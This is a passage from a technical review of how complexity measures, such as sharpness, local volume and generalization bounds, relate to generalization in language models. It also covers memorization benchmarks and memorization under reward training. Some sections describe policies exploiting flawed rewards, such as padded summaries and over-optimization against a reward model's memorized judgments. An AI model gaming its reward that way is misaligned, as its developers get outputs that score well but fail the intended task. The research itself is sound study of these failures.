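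Comparisons between models can still work. Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained an image network to do badly on held-out photos, and its local volume was smaller than a normal network's, although both fit their training data. When they varied the tolerance, the volume of Pythia 31M shrank about as fast as it would for a loss that is quadratic in every direction. So when the region is defined by behavior, the exponent reflects the number of weights, and only the region's size carries information about what the model has learned. Rescaling the weights can change that size even though the function stays the same, because the rescaled weights have a different probability under random initialization.

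### Outputs and activations

A measure that uses only the model's outputs avoids this problem. The simplest is input sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a function $f$ of numerical inputs, it is the norm of the derivative, $\|\partial f(x)/\partial x\|$, averaged over typical inputs. A reward model has a single output, so one backward pass per text (the procedure that also computes gradients in training) gives the whole derivative. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so one estimates the norm from a few random combinations of outputs.

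Because words aren't numbers, one can't take a derivative with respect to them directly. One can take it with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, but this brings back the rescaling problem, because making the embeddings larger and the first layer correspondingly smaller changes the derivative without changing the model's outputs. Replacing or deleting words and recording how the output changes avoids this problem but requires many more evaluations. Sensitivity also depends on the units of the output. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten makes the sensitivity ten times as large without changing any ranking.

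A reward model with low sensitivity can also be a bad one. A good reward model's score should change a lot when someone inserts "not" into a factual claim. A reward that only counts words changes by the same small amount whichever word someone adds, so it is very smooth, but training a summarizer on it leads to padded summaries.

Effective rank describes the activations, the numbers that a layer produces while the model processes text. A layer may have 4,000 units whose activity varies along only a handful of independent directions. To find out, one runs a sample of texts through the model, computes the covariance matrix of the activations, and divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get shares $p_i$. A common definition is

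$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions hold equal shares of the variance, and about 1.2 when the shares are 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent. Simpler variants count the directions needed to cover, say, 90 percent of the variance. Information-bottleneck methods apply a related idea during training by limiting how many bits of information about the input a representation may keep.

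The result depends on the sample, since a hundred texts can't reveal more than a hundred directions, and a sample of similar texts will make any model look simple. Rescaling single units also changes the shares, even when the next layer compensates exactly, although multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not. The number also doesn't show what the directions represent. If a reward model's activity has collapsed onto a single direction, that direction may represent the quality of the summary or its length.

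### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it uses | Cost on a trained model | Does it survive rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights, VC dimension | Architecture only | None for the count; theory for the VC dimension | Yes, but it is the same for every model with that architecture |
| Rademacher complexity | Architecture and training inputs | Repeated training on random labels | Yes, for the same reason |
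| Compressed size | Weights | One compression and one test of the compressed model | Depends on the compression method |
| PAC-Bayes or variational bits | A spread of weights and a prior | Further training to fit the spread | No, with the usual bell-curve prior |
| Prequential code length | Loss on each example before training on it | Nothing extra if training used each example once; otherwise several retrainings | Yes |
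| Sharpness | Loss at disturbed weights | From two passes over some data to many | No |
| Gradient norm | Slope of the loss | One gradient computation | No |
| Effective dimensionality | Curvature of the loss | Many gradient-like computations | No |
| LLC | Average loss around the trained weights | About one training step per sample | Yes in theory; the estimate needs suitable step sizes |
| Local volume | Distance over which behavior stays the same | About a hundred directions, with several evaluations each | Not in general |
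| Input sensitivity | Outputs for slightly different inputs | One backward pass per text, or many evaluations | Yes with word changes; no with embeddings |
| Effective rank | Activations on a sample of texts | One pass over the sample | Yes for whole layers; no for single units |

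## Do complexity measures predict how well language models generalize?

If a measure can't predict ordinary generalization, there is little reason to expect it to predict failures in reward training, which are harder even to define. For language models, the results so far are mostly discouraging. Sharpness failed to rank fine-tuned models by how well they generalize, and sometimes ranked them backwards. Local volume distinguished an overfitted network from a normal one, but both were image classifiers. Bounds based on description length become tighter as language models grow, but they help little in choosing between two models of the same size.

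### Ranking models and comparing the ranks

The standard test comes from research on image classifiers. One trains many networks with different settings, ranks them by the measure, ranks them again by generalization gap or test error, and compares the two rankings. Kendall's rank correlation puts the agreement into one number. For $M$ models with measured values $s_i$ and test errors $t_i$, it is

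$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(t_i-t_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i-s_j)$$

Each pair of models adds 1 to the sum if the model with the higher value also has the higher error, and subtracts 1 if it has the lower error. Four models form six pairs, so if five pairs agree and one disagrees, the sum is 4 and $\tau$ is 4/6, or 0.67. At $\tau = 0$ the measure orders pairs no better than chance, and at $\tau = 0.4$ it orders 70 percent of them correctly.

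Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2019 with more than 40 measures and over 10,000 image classifiers. Networks with a larger VC dimension tended to generalize better, the opposite of what the measure predicts. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports that sharpness did well. But *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two of the measures, which combined sharpness with the size of the weights, scored only 0.360 and 0.398. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference.

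Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that this way of testing can hide the cases in which a measure fails. They said researchers should check how a measure performs in its worst settings as well as on average. Later results on Transformers suggest their concern was justified.

### Fine-tuned Transformers on familiar and shifted data

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, which disturbs each weight in proportion to its size so that rescaling the layers no longer changes the result. Their language model was BERT, a 2018 Transformer that developers fine-tune to classify text. Other researchers had already fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They changed only the random seed, which sets the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Andriushchenko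 and colleagues measured the sharpness of 50 of these models.

The models all did about equally well on new MNLI examples. They differed widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share words but often differ in meaning. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", although the second sentence contains every word of the first. A model that relies on shared words gets such pairs wrong. On one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, which left large differences for a complexity measure to predict.

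The table shows the rank correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error for the smallest disturbance that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried on each group. If flatter models generalize better, the correlations should be positive.

| Models | What differs between them | New data from the same source | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 |
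| 72 image classifiers based on CLIP | Learning rate, training length and other settings | 0.19 | −0.57 to 0.09 |
| ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, data augmentation and other settings | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Vision Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | The same | −0.68 | −0.63 |

With 50 models, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so the 0.04 for BERT isn't evidence that sharpness predicts generalization. It isn't strong evidence against sharpness either, since the models had nearly the same error on MNLI. HANS is the fairer test, and there the correlation has the opposite sign from the one expected.

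Averaging sharpness over random disturbances instead of taking the worst one made the sign of the correlation more clearly wrong. On the part of HANS that tests shared words, the correlation reached −0.58, so the sharper model made fewer mistakes in 79 percent of pairs. Doubling the size of the disturbance weakened the correlation to −0.16. The sign may be negative because looking for shared words is a simpler rule than parsing the sentence, so the models that rely on it may be flatter. Nobody has shown this for these models, but it would fit the general problem that a simpler rule can be wrong.

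The results for CLIP, an image model trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, have a clearer explanation. Fine-tuning CLIP with a high learning rate makes larger changes to its original features, which help it with sketches and other unusual images. In these experiments, higher learning rates went with flatter solutions and more errors on unusual images, so the flattest models were often the ones that fine-tuning had damaged most.

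Andriushchenko and colleagues also found no support for the weaker claim that the flattest models generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. Among 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the flattest by one version of the measure tended to have the highest test error. Another version had almost no relation to test error.

The choice of version can change the sign of the correlation. For the ResNets in the table, the correlation went from −0.36 to 0.26 when the disturbance was eight times as large, and from −0.36 to 0.30 when each network's outputs were divided by their spread. This division makes sense because once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs lowers the loss and makes the network look flatter without changing any answer. Still, someone who tries a dozen versions will probably find one that correlates with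 test error, and it may not work on the next set of models.

### Do the symmetries of attention explain the failure?

Adaptive sharpness corrects for scaling, but attention allows many other changes that leave the model's behavior the same. An attention head compares words through the product of its query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$, and for any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_Q W_K^\top = (W_Q A)\,(W_K A^{-\top})^\top$$

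One can therefore mix the query numbers in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the keys. In a head with 64 query numbers, $A$ has 4,096 entries, and scaling each number separately uses only 64 of them. The value and output weights can be changed in the same way. The standard version of BERT has 144 heads, so its weights can move in more than a million directions without changing what the model computes. The two small matrices of a LoRA update can also be mixed in this way.

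In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that sharpness failed to predict generalization in Transformers because of these symmetries. Their geodesic sharpness treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measures disturbances along the shortest paths through the curved space of such points. Approximating these paths by straight lines gives the older adaptive sharpness, but they found that the correlation with generalization returned only when they included the curvature. They report a strong correlation for large Transformers that classify images or text, stronger than any they knew of from earlier work.

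So part of the earlier failure probably came from the way people measured flatness. But the new result is for classifiers, and even after removing the symmetries, we still have to choose which kind of flatness to measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. With a suitable correction for scale, the model's average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values. Multiplying $u$ and dividing $v$ by the same factor changes neither measure.

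Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, one with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first looks flatter by the average-case measure (1 versus 2), while the second looks flatter by the worst-case measure (0.5 versus 1). The average-case measure is the better guide if the true rule depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends on many. Even in this simple setting, the right measure reached a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss. For natural language, nobody knows in advance which measure is right.

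*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that such weight changes don't affect, based on the entropy of the loss's curvature. It reports that the measure correlates strongly with generalization, and that penalizing it during training works better than earlier methods of finding flat solutions. The second result is limited evidence that the measure predicts generalization because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a quantity can be worth penalizing in training and still be a poor predictor. For example, penalizing large weights often improves test performance, but rescaling a network can change the size of its weights without changing its outputs.

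### One recipe or many

Among the ResNets in the table that were trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatness correlated strongly with better generalization. The correlation broke down when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all the networks together.

For example, suppose three networks trained with recipe A have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 8, 9 and 10 percent, while three trained with a better recipe, B, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 4, 5 and 6 percent. In the six pairs that share a recipe, the sharper network always has the higher error. But in the nine pairs that compare a network from A with one from B, the sharper network always has the lower error. The overall correlation is therefore (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2.

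The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, is one of the main things that sharpness picks up. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\frac{h}{2}w^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta h w_t = (1-\eta h)\,w_t$$

If the curvature $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step takes the weight further from the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1, training can't settle where the curvature exceeds 20, while at 0.01 the limit is 200. Real training uses small batches and other refinements that shift the limit, but higher learning rates still tend to give flatter solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates also tend to give lower adaptive sharpness in both ResNets and vision Transformers.

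Sharpness looks like a good predictor when a high learning rate helps, as it often does for image networks trained from scratch, but it predicts the wrong direction when a high learning rate hurts, as it did for CLIP on unusual images. This explanation can't be tested on the BERT models because they all had the same learning rate.

Cheng and colleagues have the best evidence that a measure can work across recipes, though it comes from image classifiers. They compared pairs of networks on sharpness and complexity, and predicted that a network would have the smaller generalization gap only if it scored better on both. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. When they pooled networks of four architectures and used the size of the weights as the complexity measure, the predictions were wrong for 62 to 66 percent of pairs if they measured sharpness by the curvature at the solution. The predictions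 were wrong for 28 to 30 percent if they measured sharpness by randomly changing each weight, typically by half its size.

The predictions became far more accurate when Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the function norm, their term for the size of the network's raw outputs on a fixed set of images. With either kind of sharpness, the prediction was then wrong in only 2 to 4 percent of pairs. The function norm stays the same when the weights change but the outputs don't, which may explain why it is more reliable when architectures differ.

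The function norm may predict generalization less well for language models. It did worse on a vision Transformer, where 9 to 41 percent of its predictions were wrong depending on the sharpness measure, and on one convolutional network, where about 30 percent were wrong with every sharpness measure. These error rates also leave out every pair in which sharpness and complexity favor different networks. The function norm may also partly measure overconfidence, because Cheng and colleagues define the generalization gap by loss rather than accuracy. If a network scores a wrong answer 5 points above the right one, its loss is about 5 nats, and doubling all its outputs raises the loss to about 10 nats without changing any answers.

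They also tested a measure based on the spectrum of the weight matrices. This measure is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's matrix can stretch a vector. When they pooled architectures, it predicted generalization about as badly as the size of the weights did, and it has no natural extension to vision Transformers.

An early warning for reward training has to work across runs that differ in learning rate, KL penalty, data and algorithm. A measure that mostly reflects the learning rate would give developers information they already have. It might still help them compare models trained with a single recipe, but they would have to check it again whenever the recipe changed. Even with a fixed recipe, a measure may not work. The BERT models differed only in their random seeds, and sharpness still gave no useful ranking of them on HANS.

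### Memorizing against generalizing

Distinguishing a network that has overfitted from one that hasn't, when both fit the training data, should be an easier test for a complexity measure than ranking many similar networks. Scherlis and Belrose made this comparison by measuring the local volume of two image networks, each with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally, and the other had an extra term in its loss that encouraged mistakes on held-out photos.

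The second network's volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but ended up smaller. It fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time the loss on the held-out photos and the loss on ordinary new images diverged strongly. This timing fits the idea that the volume shrinks as the network overfits. Scherlis and Belrose could also detect the difference using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. A practical warning needs to work this way, without requiring anyone to know where the model fails.

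However, the test favored the complexity measure, because the overfitted network had to learn to get specific images wrong, and storing those mistakes takes information. Ordinary overfitting, in which the network isn't trained to make mistakes, may increase complexity much less.

For language models, Scherlis and Belrose show only that the local volume of Pythia 31M shrinks during training. They expected this because a model takes more bits to describe as it learns. Local volume is therefore informative about overfitting only when comparing models that fit the training data about equally well.

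A follow-up study by EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, got less encouraging results. The researchers first tested untrained networks with random weights, varying the number of layers, the type of unit and the scale of the weights, with 100 random seeds for each combination. Earlier work had found that more layers and larger weights make random networks compute more complicated functions, so the local volumes of such networks should have been smaller, but the researchers didn't observe this.

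EleutherAI then trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Small networks often memorize the training sums first and much later suddenly start getting new sums right, which researchers call grokking. Networks with ReLU units had similar local volumes to networks with GELU units, a smoother alternative, but more of the GELU networks grokked. The volume at the end of training didn't correlate well with how the networks had learned. EleutherAI concluded that a single number is unlikely to capture everything that makes a network more likely to learn some solutions than others.

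The two studies are compatible, because Scherlis and Belrose compared two networks with the same architecture, while EleutherAI compared networks with different units and depths. Like sharpness, local volume may predict generalization only when little else varies between the networks. The estimates also fall far below the true volume, and the gap could differ between architectures, so estimation error may partly explain the EleutherAI result.

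### Guarantees for Transformers

A generalization bound, unlike a rank correlation, limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A bound can be correct without helping to rank models. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives a bound from sharpness for small Transformers that learn rules about strings of zeros and ones. Each rule is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity indicates whether the number of ones in certain positions is even.

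The researchers calculate sharpness and weight size for a hand-designed Transformer that computes the rule exactly, not for the trained model. They then assume that training finds a solution where both are no higher. In their experiments, both were about 100 times lower in trained models. The main sharpness term grows in proportion to the number of parities and to the cube of the number of positions in each, so going from two positions to four makes it eight times as large.

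The bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples for ten parities of two positions each in 20-bit strings. This version of the bound uses an experimental estimate for one of its terms. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, although only about a million different 20-bit strings exist. The theory explains why some rules are harder to learn than others, but it is still far from applying to natural language.

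Finzi and colleagues work with ordinary pretraining, on the Pythia models. They consider compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data so as to reach the lowest loss and uses about 20 tokens of text per weight. For a model stored at reduced precision and mixed with a little random guessing, their bound has this form:

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R} + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{(loss added by reduced precision)}, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\log 2$$

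Here $R$ is the expected loss when the next token is redrawn, $\hat{R}$ is the training loss of the original model, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the number of bits per weight. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The complexity $C$ is roughly the size of the stored model divided by the amount of training text.

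At 4 bits per weight, $C$ is about 0.14 whatever the size of the model, because a larger model also trains on proportionally more text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the term $C\log V$ contributes 1.5 nats and $\sqrt{2C}$ another 0.5, and neither shrinks with scale. The variation in the loss, $\Sigma$, does shrink. In the curve that Finzi and colleagues fitted, it falls from about 0.75 at 70 million weights to 0.31 at 7 billion, which reduces its term from about 0.28 to 0.12 nats. Reduced precision also degrades larger models less. The guaranteed gap therefore improves with scale, but at these sizes only by a fraction of a nat out of more than two. Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because its compression to 4 bits failed.

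Estimating the information in the model by prequential coding, instead of counting stored bits, gives a much larger improvement. That information grows only with the square root of model size, while the training text grows in proportion to model size, so a model with 100 times the weights has about a tenth of the complexity per token, $C$. This cuts $C\log V$ to a tenth and $\sqrt{2C}$ to about a third. If the trend continues, this version of the bound becomes the tighter one only for models larger than those tested.

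The bounds leave a lot unexplained. When a language model reads each text only once, its actual generalization gap is close to zero, far below the two nats that the bound allows. If $C$ is measured by counting stored bits, two models with the same size, precision and amount of training text have the same $C$, even if one learned much more useful rules than the other. Finzi and colleagues doubt that any simple bound could capture the small differences between architectures. They also don't know why language models take in so little information per token. They infer this from the training curve, which has not itself been explained yet.

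The bound also covers only how well a model predicts the next token in existing text, not the quality of the text it generates. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding that quality may be more relevant. It is certainly more relevant for reward training, because the reward depends on text that the policy has written.

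## How hard can a task get before a model relies on memory?

Measures based on a model's weights have a poor record of predicting how well language models generalize. Another approach is to measure the complexity of the tasks. In *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models increasingly complex tasks and looked for the level at which accuracy depended most on whether the examples were familiar. The method needs only the model's answers, so rescaling the weights can't affect the result, and it works for models whose weights are secret.

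### Familiar and unfamiliar lists

The Scylla framework has 20 tasks, most of them about short lists of whole numbers. Seventeen fall into five levels of time complexity, which is how fast the number of steps in an algorithm grows with the length $N$ of its input. The last column of the table illustrates the levels by counting what someone trying every possibility would have to check in a list of ten numbers.

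| Level | Time complexity | Example | To check in a list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N$ | Find the smallest number | 10 numbers |
| 2 | $N$ to $N^2$ | Find two numbers with a given sum | 45 pairs |
| 3 | $N^2$ to $N^3$ | Find three numbers with a given sum | 120 triples |
| 4 | $N^3$ to $N^4$ | Find four numbers with a given sum | 210 sets of four |
| 5 | $2^N$ | Find any subset with a given sum | 1,024 subsets |

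The lists usually have between 4 and 16 numbers at every level. Qi and colleagues kept the length steady because language models do worse on long inputs whatever the task, and they wanted harder tasks to differ only in the reasoning required.

Developers rarely publish their models' training data, so Qi and colleagues asked each model to make up at least 10,000 inputs for each task, assuming that these would resemble the lists it was trained on. Most of the numbers were below 100. These lists became the in-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples had the same list lengths but used numbers up to 9,999 that the model hadn't produced. An in-distribution list might start with 8, 14 and 20, and an out-of-distribution one with 4331, 7679 and 6499. Each model then solved 256 examples of each kind per task, reasoning step by step.

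If $A_{\text{ID}}$ is the accuracy on familiar lists and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ the accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the gap and the overall generalization score are

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\, A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}), \qquad S = A_{\text{OOD}} - \text{gap}$$

A model that solves 80 percent of the familiar lists and 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones has a gap of 20 points and a score of 0.4. The score is negative if the model is more than twice as accurate on familiar lists as on unfamiliar ones.

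### The gap grows, then shrinks

As the tasks got harder, the gap typically widened, peaked and narrowed again. Qi and colleagues call the level with the widest gap the critical complexity and interpret it as the point where a model relies most on memory. In the Qwen1.5 family, the peak was at level 1 for models with 1.8 and 4 billion weights, level 2 for those with 7 to 32 billion, and level 4 for those with 72 and 110 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, it moved from level 2 at 8 billion weights to level 3 at 70 billion and level 4 at 405 billion.

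The level at which a model peaks depends on more than its size. Three generations of Qwen models with 7 billion weights peaked at levels 2, 3 and 4, so better training probably helps too. GPT-4o-mini peaked at a higher level than GPT-4o, which Qi and colleagues believe is the larger model.

The 28 models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. At level 4, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 0.516, while the one with 70 billion weights scored −0.233, a score that implies a gap of at least 23 points. The best model was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored 0.949 at level 4 and 0.68 at level 5. Its critical complexity was level 5, but its score of 0.68 means the gap there was at most 16 points. The scale ends at level 5, so the model's gap may be widest on harder tasks that weren't tested.

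Small differences can change where the peak falls. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had nearly the same scores at level 3 (−0.109 and −0.087) and at level 4 (−0.218 and −0.233), yet Llama 3 peaked at level 4 and Llama 3.1 at level 3. With 256 examples of each kind, chance can easily shift the gap on one task by four or five points.

### Why a small gap is ambiguous

The gap shrinks at the hardest levels because the model fails on both kinds of list. These invented accuracies show the pattern:

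| Task | Familiar lists | Unfamiliar lists | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest number | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 0.97 |
| Two numbers | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.65 |
| Three numbers | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.00 |
| Four numbers | 35% | 15% | 20 points | −0.05 |
| Any subset | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 0.04 |

The gap is one point for both the easiest task, where the model has a method that works for any list, and the hardest, where it has no method that works and familiar numbers don't help. The generalization score distinguishes these two cases, but it is higher for subsets than for sets of four, even though the model is worse at subsets on both kinds of list. The real scores of Llama 3.1 70B also rose, from −0.233 at level 4 to −0.015 at level 5.

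The critical complexity also depends on whether accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar numbers is compared by difference or by ratio. In the table, the difference is largest with three numbers. But when the numbers are unfamiliar, the model keeps half of its accuracy with three numbers and only 43 percent of it with four, so by the ratio it depends more on familiarity with four.

Almost any two accuracy curves that start near 100 percent and end near zero will produce a gap of this shape if one falls earlier than the other. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found the same shape in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared models that reason at length with versions that don't. On puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, the two did about equally well at small sizes, the reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both scored zero at large sizes. Those models are old too, and the puzzle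 size at which they failed is a poor guide to where current ones fail. But nobody would explain that gap by memorization, so the gap in Scylla isn't proof of memorization.

Unfamiliar lists may simply be harder. Their larger numbers give the model more digits to add, and the lists tend to have fewer solutions. Ten numbers below 100 have 1,024 subsets, whose sums are all below 1,000, so some subsets must share a sum and a target can often be reached in several ways. Ten numbers below 10,000 have just as many subsets spread over a range a hundred times as wide, and usually only one fits. Scylla includes tasks that would help separate these explanations, such as finding three numbers whose sum is a multiple of ten. Only the last digits matter in those tasks, so if the gap were just as wide on them, the size of the numbers would be a less likely cause.

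### Difficulty for a language model

Scylla's levels also assume that tasks with a higher time complexity are harder for language models. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) tested a version of this assumption with five open models and twelve tasks, several of them the same as Scylla's. The rank correlations between the tasks' time complexity and the number of tokens the models wrote to solve them were only 0.01 to 0.21. Sorting a list took 5,466 tokens on average and finding a subset with a given sum took 3,508, though the subset task is at the top of Scylla's scale and sorting is at level 2. Sorting requires writing out the whole list in order, while a model looking for a subset can try a few promising combinations and stop when one works.

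Wu and colleagues propose a different scale. They let a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, cut the reasoning off at various points from 1,000 tokens onward, and ask for an answer each time. A task's LLM Complexity is the area above the resulting accuracy curve, with the token budget $b$ on a logarithmic axis:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\log b_{\max} - \log b_{\min}} \int_{\log b_{\min}}^{\log b_{\max}} \text{Acc}(b)\; d\log b$$

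For example, suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time after 1,000 tokens, 60 percent after 4,000 and 80 percent after 16,000. The two steps are equally long on the logarithmic axis, and their average accuracies are 40 and 70 percent. The area under the curve is therefore 0.55, and the complexity is 0.45.

Different models ranked the tasks similarly on this scale, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. Counting the tokens in each model's reasoning did just as well, at 0.84. The new measure did better on nine tasks that involved applying real rules, such as airline baggage fees and tax regulations, where the correlation between models was 0.94, compared with 0.70 for token counts. It also changed less when the researchers reworded the prompt. On 200 math problems, it had almost no correlation with difficulty labels meant to reflect human judgment, so how hard a person finds a problem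 is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model needs.

This doesn't refute Scylla's ordering. Wu and colleagues used lists of 10 to 100 numbers, and sorting 100 numbers takes much more writing than sorting the short lists in Scylla. Most models also scored lower at Scylla's higher levels. But if some tasks are easier for models than their level suggests, the peak could appear in the wrong place. LLM Complexity could replace the levels but not the gap, because it doesn't distinguish familiar examples from unfamiliar ones.

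### Before and after reward training

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a reward-trained model with its starting model on Scylla or a similar scale. Reward training may have contributed to o1-mini's high scores, since reasoning models learn much of their behavior through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't released o1-mini's starting model.

The nearest test varies difficulty instead of familiarity. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on math problems from the two lowest complexity levels, rewarding correct answers. They compared it with its starting model on new problems from those levels and on harder ones. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points on the harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But a harder problem requires more work even from a model that has learned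 the right method, so a lower score on it isn't a sign of memorization. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) treats solving problems that need more complex solutions than any in training as a separate kind of generalization.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, did test for memorization at equal difficulty. Their puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is which. The researchers changed one person's statement or reordered the statements, then calculated

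$$\text{memorization score} = \text{accuracy on training puzzles} \times (1 - \text{share still solved after the change})$$

A model scores 0.18 if it solves 90 percent of its training puzzles and still solves 80 percent of those solved puzzles after the change. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in this score. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers raised the score quickly and improved accuracy only slightly. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence against simple prompt overfitting in that experiment, but Xie and colleagues didn't report the score separately for easy and hard puzzles. The contrast between the two methods may also depend on the data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a very simplified model, that fine-tuning on examples also generalizes to solution methods that the examples cover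 well.

The *Logic-RL* results also show that comparisons of accuracy gaps can easily be misread. The model trained on puzzles with three to seven people. Before training, it solved 2 percent of the seven-person puzzles and 1 percent of the eight-person ones. After training, it solved 80 percent and 67 percent. The gap grew from 1 percentage point to 13 because the model had become much better at both.

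Qi has put Scylla's code online as *SCYLLA*, so anyone with a reward-trained model and its starting model could run the missing test. If accuracy on unfamiliar lists rose at the harder levels, training would have taught the model methods that carry over. If accuracy rose only on familiar lists, prompt overfitting would be the likelier explanation. The test wouldn't detect over-optimization, which can occur without a gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar lists.

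There is some direct evidence that reward training causes more memorization on harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions with rewards that depended only on the final answer. The models often wrote false statements while reasoning toward a correct answer, and training reinforced those statements along with the answer. In multiple-choice tests after training, the models picked these false statements more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. A weak KL penalty made little difference.

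The effect was strongest for questions that the model rarely got right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that the training algorithm, GRPO, may be responsible. It has the model answer each question several times and measures each reward against the average for that question, in units of the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets a weight of

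$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A correct answer has a weight of 2.6 if it is the only one out of eight, but 0.4 if seven are correct, so a false statement that accompanies a correct answer is reinforced much more strongly when correct answers are rare. Questions the model never gets right provide no learning signal, so this kind of memorization should be greatest on questions it can only just answer.

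## What do reward models memorize from preference data?

Reward models memorize judgments about responses that annotators rarely compare, because a single judgment can push such a response's score up or down without limit. Atmakuru and Goyal found a similar pattern in policies, which memorize most from questions they rarely get right. Reward models also memorize individual pairs that contradict the general rules they have learned. Those rules are often based on length or on the style of a particular chatbot.

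### One comparison, unlimited reward

Suppose annotators compare summaries A and B 1,000 times and prefer A 730 times. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred, which means scoring A higher than B by $\log(730/270)$, or about 1 point. A larger gap would lower the loss on the 730 comparisons where annotators preferred A but raise it by more on the 270 where they preferred B.

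Now suppose annotators compare a third summary, C, with A just once, and C wins. There are no defeats to hold C's score back:

| C's lead over A | Predicted chance that C wins | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

A larger lead always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. But once the lead is a few points, each further point takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before, so the damage depends on how long training lasts.

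*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses this example to explain both reward-model error and over-optimization. If A has a true reward of 1 and B and C have true rewards of 0, C has a 27 percent chance of winning its only comparison with A. If C wins, a fully trained reward model ranks it first, and a policy that maximizes this reward without a KL penalty always writes C. The 1,000 comparisons between A and B don't help, because they contain no information about C.

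They prove that this can happen with any amount of data. For every dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a problem with three responses, A, B and C, where the fully trained reward model has at least a 9 percent chance of having an arbitrarily larger loss on new data than the true rewards. In the proof, each of the $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of comparing A with C, and otherwise compares A with B. The chance of exactly one comparison with C is about 37 percent, and C wins it 27 percent of the time, which gives just under 10 percent. When this happens, the policy also loses a full point of true reward.

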